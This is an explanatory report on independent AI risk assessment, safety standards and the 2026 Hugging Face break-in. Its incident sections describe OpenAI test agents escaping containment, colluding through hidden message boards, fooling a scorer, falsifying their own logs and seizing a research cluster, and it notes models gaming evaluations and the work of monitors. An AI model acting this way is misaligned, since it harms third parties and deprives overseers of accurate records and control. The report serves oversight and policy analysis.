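# Independent scientific assessment of AI risk and the case for international safety standards

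## Who assesses AI risk, and what independence, standards and early warning mean

Independent assessment of AI risk is the testing and study of advanced AI systems by people outside the control of the companies that build them. It mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards stop it from doing. An evaluator might test, for instance, whether a model can break into a computer network unaided. Most evaluation now happens inside the companies or on their terms. Three connected proposals would change that. The first would protect the independence of the scientists who assess AI risk, the second would establish agreed safety procedures that apply in every country, and the third would create an international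 early-warning system to collect and sort reports of danger and alert those who can act before harm spreads.

### Who does the testing

A developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) usually tests a model before release and publishes the results in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who ran the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The cards show little outside evaluation, and the same outside evaluators recur across developers. Developers describe outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, sets out a process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work, while third parties confirm claims or add expertise "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook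 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

Those outsiders are mostly firms and non-profits that work by invitation or under contract. Academics also publish findings about frontier models, often without any arrangement with the developer.

Some governments have their own testers. Britain's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began building its evaluation team in November 2023. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*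 (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, in addition to renegotiated 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that year, the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

International panels assess the combined evidence from other people's tests and studies, and run no tests themselves. The best-known panel produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel.

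### Five questions about independence

An independent assessor is a person or body that judges an AI system's risks without the developer controlling its selection, pay, access or right to publish. Few assessors fully meet this definition. An assessor can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who chooses the assessor, who pays it, who grants it access, who controls publication, and who can dismiss or punish it.

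Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier AI companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. This may be because the developer holds the data, logs and model access that testing requires, and not necessarily because of bad faith.

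When clients can choose who assesses them, the results can be skewed even if every assessor is honest, because the more lenient assessors get the business. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, the grades stopped reflecting the real risk, investors relied on them anyway, and the securities collapsed along with the housing market.

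An assessor who depends on a client's fees also has something to lose by displeasing that client. In an experiment on auditors in India, economists measured how much this can distort results. The same conflict of interest already exists in AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators who help test their models, though this doesn't show that any particular result was false.

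Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan of how poor access to data can weaken an audit. The state's unemployment agency relied on outside developers to answer requests for data about an algorithmic system it used. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly and on time. The audits suffered even though the software's makers had neither chosen nor paid the auditor. Evaluators of frontier models often work under similar limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how limited access to the model, limited information and little time can make an evaluation less rigorous.

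Control over publication became an issue in Washington in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, from unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the American centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, then wrote to two senior White House officials asking them to let the centre publish where possible. In July the centre still released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute. There can be good reasons to withhold findings. A detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks may help attackers, and Budd accepts in his letter the security case for involving the National Security Agency. Independence depends partly on who decides what to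 withhold, and on whether they can suppress a finding that is merely embarrassing.

The same centre provides an example of dismissal. In April 2026 Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, was removed as director four days after he started. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. This account comes from Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman and critic of the administration, who drew on press reports. He wrote that many people attribute Burns's removal to hostility towards Anthropic. Whatever the motive, a successor would have reason to take note of how quickly Burns lost the job.

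### Independent of whom, and good at what

An assessor can be independent of AI companies but controlled by a government, which may want its domestic industry to look safe, a foreign one to look dangerous, or a political promise to look kept. Control by either companies or governments is called capture, meaning that an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees or of a political patron.

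The American centre is vulnerable to pressure from both industry and the White House. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, describes it on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The page also says that the centre will work through voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to take part. The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026), that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

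Distance from government can also limit an assessor's influence, and an independent assessor that nobody in power listens to may be of little use. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, but credits it with more influence across its government, partly because its staff have close links there. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American centre.

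Independence also differs from impartiality and competence. Impartiality concerns how someone approaches the evidence, so a developer's employee can be scrupulously fair, while an outsider with no financial ties can have decided on the conclusion in advance. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff and their contractors. People who share training, friends and assumptions may overlook the same things, regardless of who pays them.

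*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, explains that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, but outsiders may lack the information and skills that good evaluations require. Even a skilled evaluator can apply a method correctly and still reach a conclusion that the method cannot support. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and argues that oversight built on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) misses how models "perform for the test". If a model behaves well because it has recognised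 a test, the results will mislead an independent evaluator as easily as the company that built the model.

### Standards, commitments, laws and treaties

In this report, a safety standard is a written, shared procedure or requirement that someone can check conduct against. It may be voluntary or binding, and four kinds of instrument can contain one.

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to do something, such as manage risk or run a test. The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following their standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A voluntary commitment is a promise, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 AI developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit. A company that breaks one risks its reputation and usually little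 else. A law binds everyone it covers, with penalties or other legal consequences for breaking it. An Illinois act of July 2026, for example, will require large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. A treaty, such as the bans on chemical and biological weapons, binds the states that join it and generally affects companies only through the laws those states then pass.

A binding instrument is not necessarily a precise one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, examined the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, and found that all three call for developers to assess large-scale risks but leave the method largely undefined. The code that accompanies the AI Act asks for "state of the art" methods, but there is no consensus on what those are. A developer could therefore comply in good faith with almost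 any procedure, and an assessor would struggle to say that the developer had fallen short.

Existing technical standards fill this gap poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts wrote most AI risk standards for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that the science of frontier models moves too fast for a stable consensus to form. Methods borrowed from other industries are only partly useful. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a serious accident by listing the combinations of component failures and human errors that could cause it and giving each a probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that this works because people can specify in advance how a reactor might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

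A standard also has to be public, because outsiders cannot check anyone's conduct against a document they haven't seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". To illustrate how quickly abilities are growing, their February 2026 report estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year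 earlier. Newer models have since exceeded that figure.

The dilemma is less evenly balanced than it sounds, because some early rules are less likely to be mistakes than others. A rule that requires a particular technical safeguard may be obsolete in a year. Requiring developers to report incidents or admit outside testers imposes some burden, but it produces the missing evidence, and legislators can revise the requirement as they learn more. Calls for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic, as they were for tobacco companies.

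A more radical reply holds that the dilemma puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that evaluations shift that burden away from AI companies. Experts cannot agree how likely an AI catastrophe is or when the most dangerous systems might arrive, but many of them warn of human extinction. Given this, the essay contends, caution is the sensible default. On this view, a developer should have to show that its model is safe, and asking outsiders to prove danger already concedes too much. The objection is strong against a regime in which a model goes on sale unless a tester finds something alarming, but much weaker against one in which release depends on passing an evaluation. Even then, somebody must judge the developer's proof, and the five questions apply to that judge as well.

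### The argument that joins the three proposals

Advocates could defend each proposal alone, but the case for taking them together is that each supplies something another lacks. Warnings need credible assessors, assessors need shared standards, and standards need evidence from incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit, such as when OpenAI agents under test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have done either but did not. The argument has five premises.

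1. Developers' own assessments are not enough, because a company with a product to release has reasons to test lightly, read the results kindly or keep them private.
2. Those who can act on a warning will heed it only if they find the assessor credible, and independence is a large part of credibility.
3. Without a shared procedure, nobody can compare findings between assessors and countries, or say when a developer has fallen short.
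4. Nobody can write or correct that procedure well without knowing what goes wrong in practice, so reports of incidents and near misses must cross company and national borders.
5. Somebody who receives a credible warning will act on it.

Some of these premises are weaker than others. The third is open to doubt because the British institute got its findings into developers' system cards before any international standard existed, so a shared procedure may help produce good warnings without being necessary for them. The fourth is limited because the gravest risks have no past cases to learn from, and assessors have to rely on near misses and laboratory tests instead.

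The fifth usually goes unstated, and it has the most direct evidence against it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and looked for what companies did about them. Of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. Such a response meant a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access that the company explicitly tied to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these flaws without saying so, and the count would miss that. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The paper compares AI with food, drugs, energy,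 transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up as well as for access.

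## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and who investigated it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out many-step tasks with little human direction. The known harm was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected the other models and datasets it hosts for customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But OpenAI's staff took more than a week to notice the attack, and the outsiders who examined the agents' records in depth did so under conditions that OpenAI set.

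### Who knew what, and when

The first signs came in late May, when an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's main public account. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that a second team found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident and repaired the faults they had found. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

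The public learned about it in stages:

- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in earlier that week and that staff had responded and closed the way in. The company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) admitted that the models were its own. A security alert had prompted an investigation on 19 July, and staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July.
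- 26 August: METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its own technical report and summary on the same day, including the signs it had missed.
- 16 November: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public.

Counting from 11 July, the public waited five days to hear of the attack, ten days to learn whose models had carried it out, and more than six weeks for a detailed explanation. Other developers had to rely on the same announcements. OpenAI admitted its models' involvement one day after its staff discovered it, so most of the delay before then came from failing to notice the attack.

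OpenAI was much slower to disclose what its team had seen in late May. Although that already counted as an incident, the company didn't describe it until its August account, three months later. An earlier warning could have helped other developers. OpenAI researchers later told METR's investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done the same.

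Hugging Face began reconstructing the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

Many details stayed private after OpenAI's admission. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for the details to be released so that others in the industry could study them. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had also used exposed credentials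 to enter four accounts on four other services.

How OpenAI learned of the break-in is still in dispute. OpenAI said in its July statement that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. The difference affects how much credit OpenAI's monitoring deserves, and an investigator with access to both companies' logs could probably settle the question quickly.

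### What METR could and could not see

In late July METR set out the questions an independent investigation of such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder's summary, these included what safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, whether particular training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that answering all of them could take weeks or months.

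On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The agreement listed seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It was also limited to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May and a later break-in, in which the agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

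Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators generous access. It handed over about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they did not see the company's report before it was published.

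On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the fuller set on the third visit. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, later wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" at that point, as Jackson and Ford report. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If it had kept to that plan, the investigators might have unknowingly published a substantially wrong account. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to.

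The three-person team also had far too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the model made errors the team missed for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could have lied without the team noticing. A public agency would face the same problem unless it had many more staff or a model it had better reason to trust.

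OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private version had more than a hundred. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from omissions disclosed in the report. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Although METR had turned down a fee, it still depended on companies' goodwill for its next investigation. OpenAI has since agreed to longer-term access for outside evaluators.

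### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's July statement gave neither number. It described "a combination of OpenAI models" that were intent on finding solutions to their test and went to Hugging Face to get them.

METR's investigators came to a different view of the motive. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer did not check this, but the agents worked together on ways to fool it, and the attack grew out of that effort. They also looked for ways to falsify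 the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages.

How to prevent such break-ins depends on the agents' motive. If agents only want the answers to a test, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer. If they are trying to hide how they cheated, the logs that monitors and investigators rely on may also be unreliable. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

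The companies' accounts do not fully match METR's. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were trying to obtain test answers. In its August account, OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but agrees that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer. A search for answers does not easily explain those later attacks, so METR's reading seems more likely.

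OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the episode mainly as a security issue and later came to see it as a case of misalignment, in which models pursue goals or use methods that their developers did not intend. The initial view may help explain why, on 5 July, staff fixed a security fault and restarted the tests without asking why the agents had been exploiting it.

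### The case for a public investigator

The week after METR's report, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian that the United States needs a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length. They wrote that several state attorneys general had shown interest in the case, but no government body had both the legal mandate and the technical expertise to investigate it. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

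The agency they propose could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they suggest that it investigate only incidents that meet clear criteria, and that each investigation cover only the incident that prompted it. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

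Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents. The board can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. With similar powers, the investigators at OpenAI could have chosen their own dates, demanded the records from late May, and questioned the staff who let the tests resume.

The NTSB also needs help from the companies it investigates, because nobody knows an aircraft better than its manufacturer. Under what it calls the party system, the board invites the airline, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and others with relevant knowledge to help gather facts under its direction. It excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties can propose conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis and the board decides the probable cause. An AI agency would need a similar arrangement,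 since METR's team relied heavily on OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the data. But the agency, not the developer, would decide who took part and what the final report contained.

The board also investigates causes and recommends changes without assigning blame. It cannot fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies and their staff have less reason to withhold information.

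California appears to have obtained less evidence from OpenAI than METR did, even though the state could compel disclosure. Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the state's complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. METR's team, which had no legal powers, had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The comparison is rough, because the state also wanted details of every incident known to the company, and the complaint gives only one side. Still, a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to let its lawyers decide what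 to hand over. This suggests that an investigator would need both the power to compel evidence and some separation from those who punish companies.

The NTSB's approach has drawbacks for AI. A full investigation often takes a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the AI model several times. Early factual reports would help, and the board already publishes preliminary ones. An agency would also have to hire people whom AI companies pay very well, and it would depend on reporting requirements to learn of incidents. It could also face political pressure, as the White House's reported pause on the American testing centre's publications suggests. An American agency could not compel a developer in another country to cooperate, though an international body of the kind scientists called for in October might help with this.

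### An engineering failure or a warning

OpenAI's account supports a fairly reassuring reading, that the company made engineering mistakes, disclosed them and began fixing them. It had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests or run the monitors that read agents' reasoning. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for all tests in which comparably capable models can use tools, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who calls OpenAI's response "extensive and transparent" and objects that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

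OpenAI published embarrassing facts that METR's investigation did not cover, including the missed signs in May. But the most important claims for the future are about how well the monitors and new safeguards work, and these rest on OpenAI's own tests because the agreement with METR excluded them. California's complaint treats the attack as a failure of engineering and oversight. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is a reason to hold the company responsible.

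Jackson and Ford see the incident as a warning about voluntary arrangements. They think OpenAI was right to bring in respected investigators, but that a company with so much at stake should not decide who investigates it and what they see. One of those investigators, Ajeya Cotra, agrees that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer access. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Others expected it to change policy in Washington. Connor Leahy of the campaign group Control AI told Fortune (2026) that people there were "already freaking out quite a bit". The UN's scientific panel has since written a brief on the incident.

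The evidence on disclosure favours this second reading. OpenAI admitted its role after Hugging Face had gone public and contacted law enforcement, when others were already looking for the culprit. Developers are under much less pressure to disclose incidents that have no outside victim. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Outsiders cannot check whether the rest were minor or whether the company counts incidents differently.

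The lawsuit could make voluntary disclosure even less attractive. Other developers have seen a company publish a detailed account of its failures and then face a suit that draws on its admissions, and some may conclude that it is safer to say less. If the law required every developer to report such incidents, competitors could no longer avoid that risk by staying quiet.

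## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies for much longer. The companies call these people embedded evaluators or assessors, meaning outsiders who have nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

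On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a six-member METR team. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

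### What outsiders could see before

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model by sending it tasks through an online interface and studying the answers. OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs early versions and final launch candidates of o3, which it released in 2025, according to the company's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model. METR expected o3 to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities, so the results may have understated what the model could do.

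Outsiders came only by invitation or under contract. Kalkar and colleagues add that some developers have wanted results extremely quickly, citing AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Evaluators wrote the standard to say what they need, so it is evidence of a common complaint but does not measure how often developers make such demands.

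Most research on access classifies its types or makes arguments about them. In their paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and knows little about it. Grey-box access allows deeper use of the model and provides substantial information about it, while white-box access lets the evaluator examine its internal workings. Embedded evaluators also have access to the company itself, which none of these levels fully covers. They can question staff, examine the systems that monitor AI agents, and read records of what those agents did.

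METR had some of this access before the September promises. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

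### What only an insider can examine

Testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the case to argue that some of the gravest risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training. Noticing this would depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot examine.

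Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a policy paper, reaches a similar conclusion based on two early trials and on-site inspection in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. In one trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

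That result is probably the best evidence for embedding evaluators, because it identified specific faults that the company could fix. But it came from one person at one company, so it provides little evidence of how often a longer visit would reveal something serious.

Embedding evaluators can also make deep access safer for the developer. A company may refuse to send sensitive data to an outside laboratory but allow an evaluator to study it on a company machine in a supervised room. However, expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, said Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

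### The terms of the agreements

Anthropic says METR's team can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment staff can. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI has given each of its four evaluators a separate task:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will look for signs that training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and will test whether safeguards would detect it.
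- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

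Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic chose METR. | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve the staff it sends. |
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but had free use of Anthropic's models. | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. |
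| What can the evaluator see? | Nearly everything that Anthropic's own risk team can. | A handful of models, selected tests and records, and some safety documents. OpenAI decides on requests for more. |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions. | Transluce writes the report. OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private. |
| Who can end it? | The arrangement is voluntary, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. | The pilot ends after six weeks. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. |

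Payment is the least troubling of these issues, although free computing is valuable and METR could not easily replace its access to Anthropic's unreleased data. The short terms at OpenAI may matter more, because an organisation that hopes to return in 2027 has a reason not to offend its host in 2026. METR's investigators had already admitted in the summer to feeling this pressure.

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Many AI safety researchers shared the criticism, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments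 under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

The agreements also fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend. The researchers want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and see any relevant information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Anthropic's open-ended arrangement comes closer to this than OpenAI's pilots do. Transluce does have the right to publish which information it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to judge whether the missing material mattered.

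### The dispute over publication

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

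The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. This is reasonable, especially as both companies are seeking very high valuations before possible stock market listings. The measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. METR has since agreed to work with both companies, so any such ban can only apply to individual staff.

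According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's reports but would keep the right to require narrow redactions.

Redactions are hard to keep narrow because the facts a company most wants to hide from competitors are often the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk. For instance, how fast a company's models are improving is commercially sensitive, but it also affects how much time everyone else has to prepare.

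METR ran into this problem in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their central estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can see how uncertain the estimate is but can do little to check it.

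The same work shows why inside access is useful. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

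METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have made that judgement with much confidence from the public report. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the review, which counts in favour of the arrangement, though it might be less willing to allow publication of a more damaging finding.

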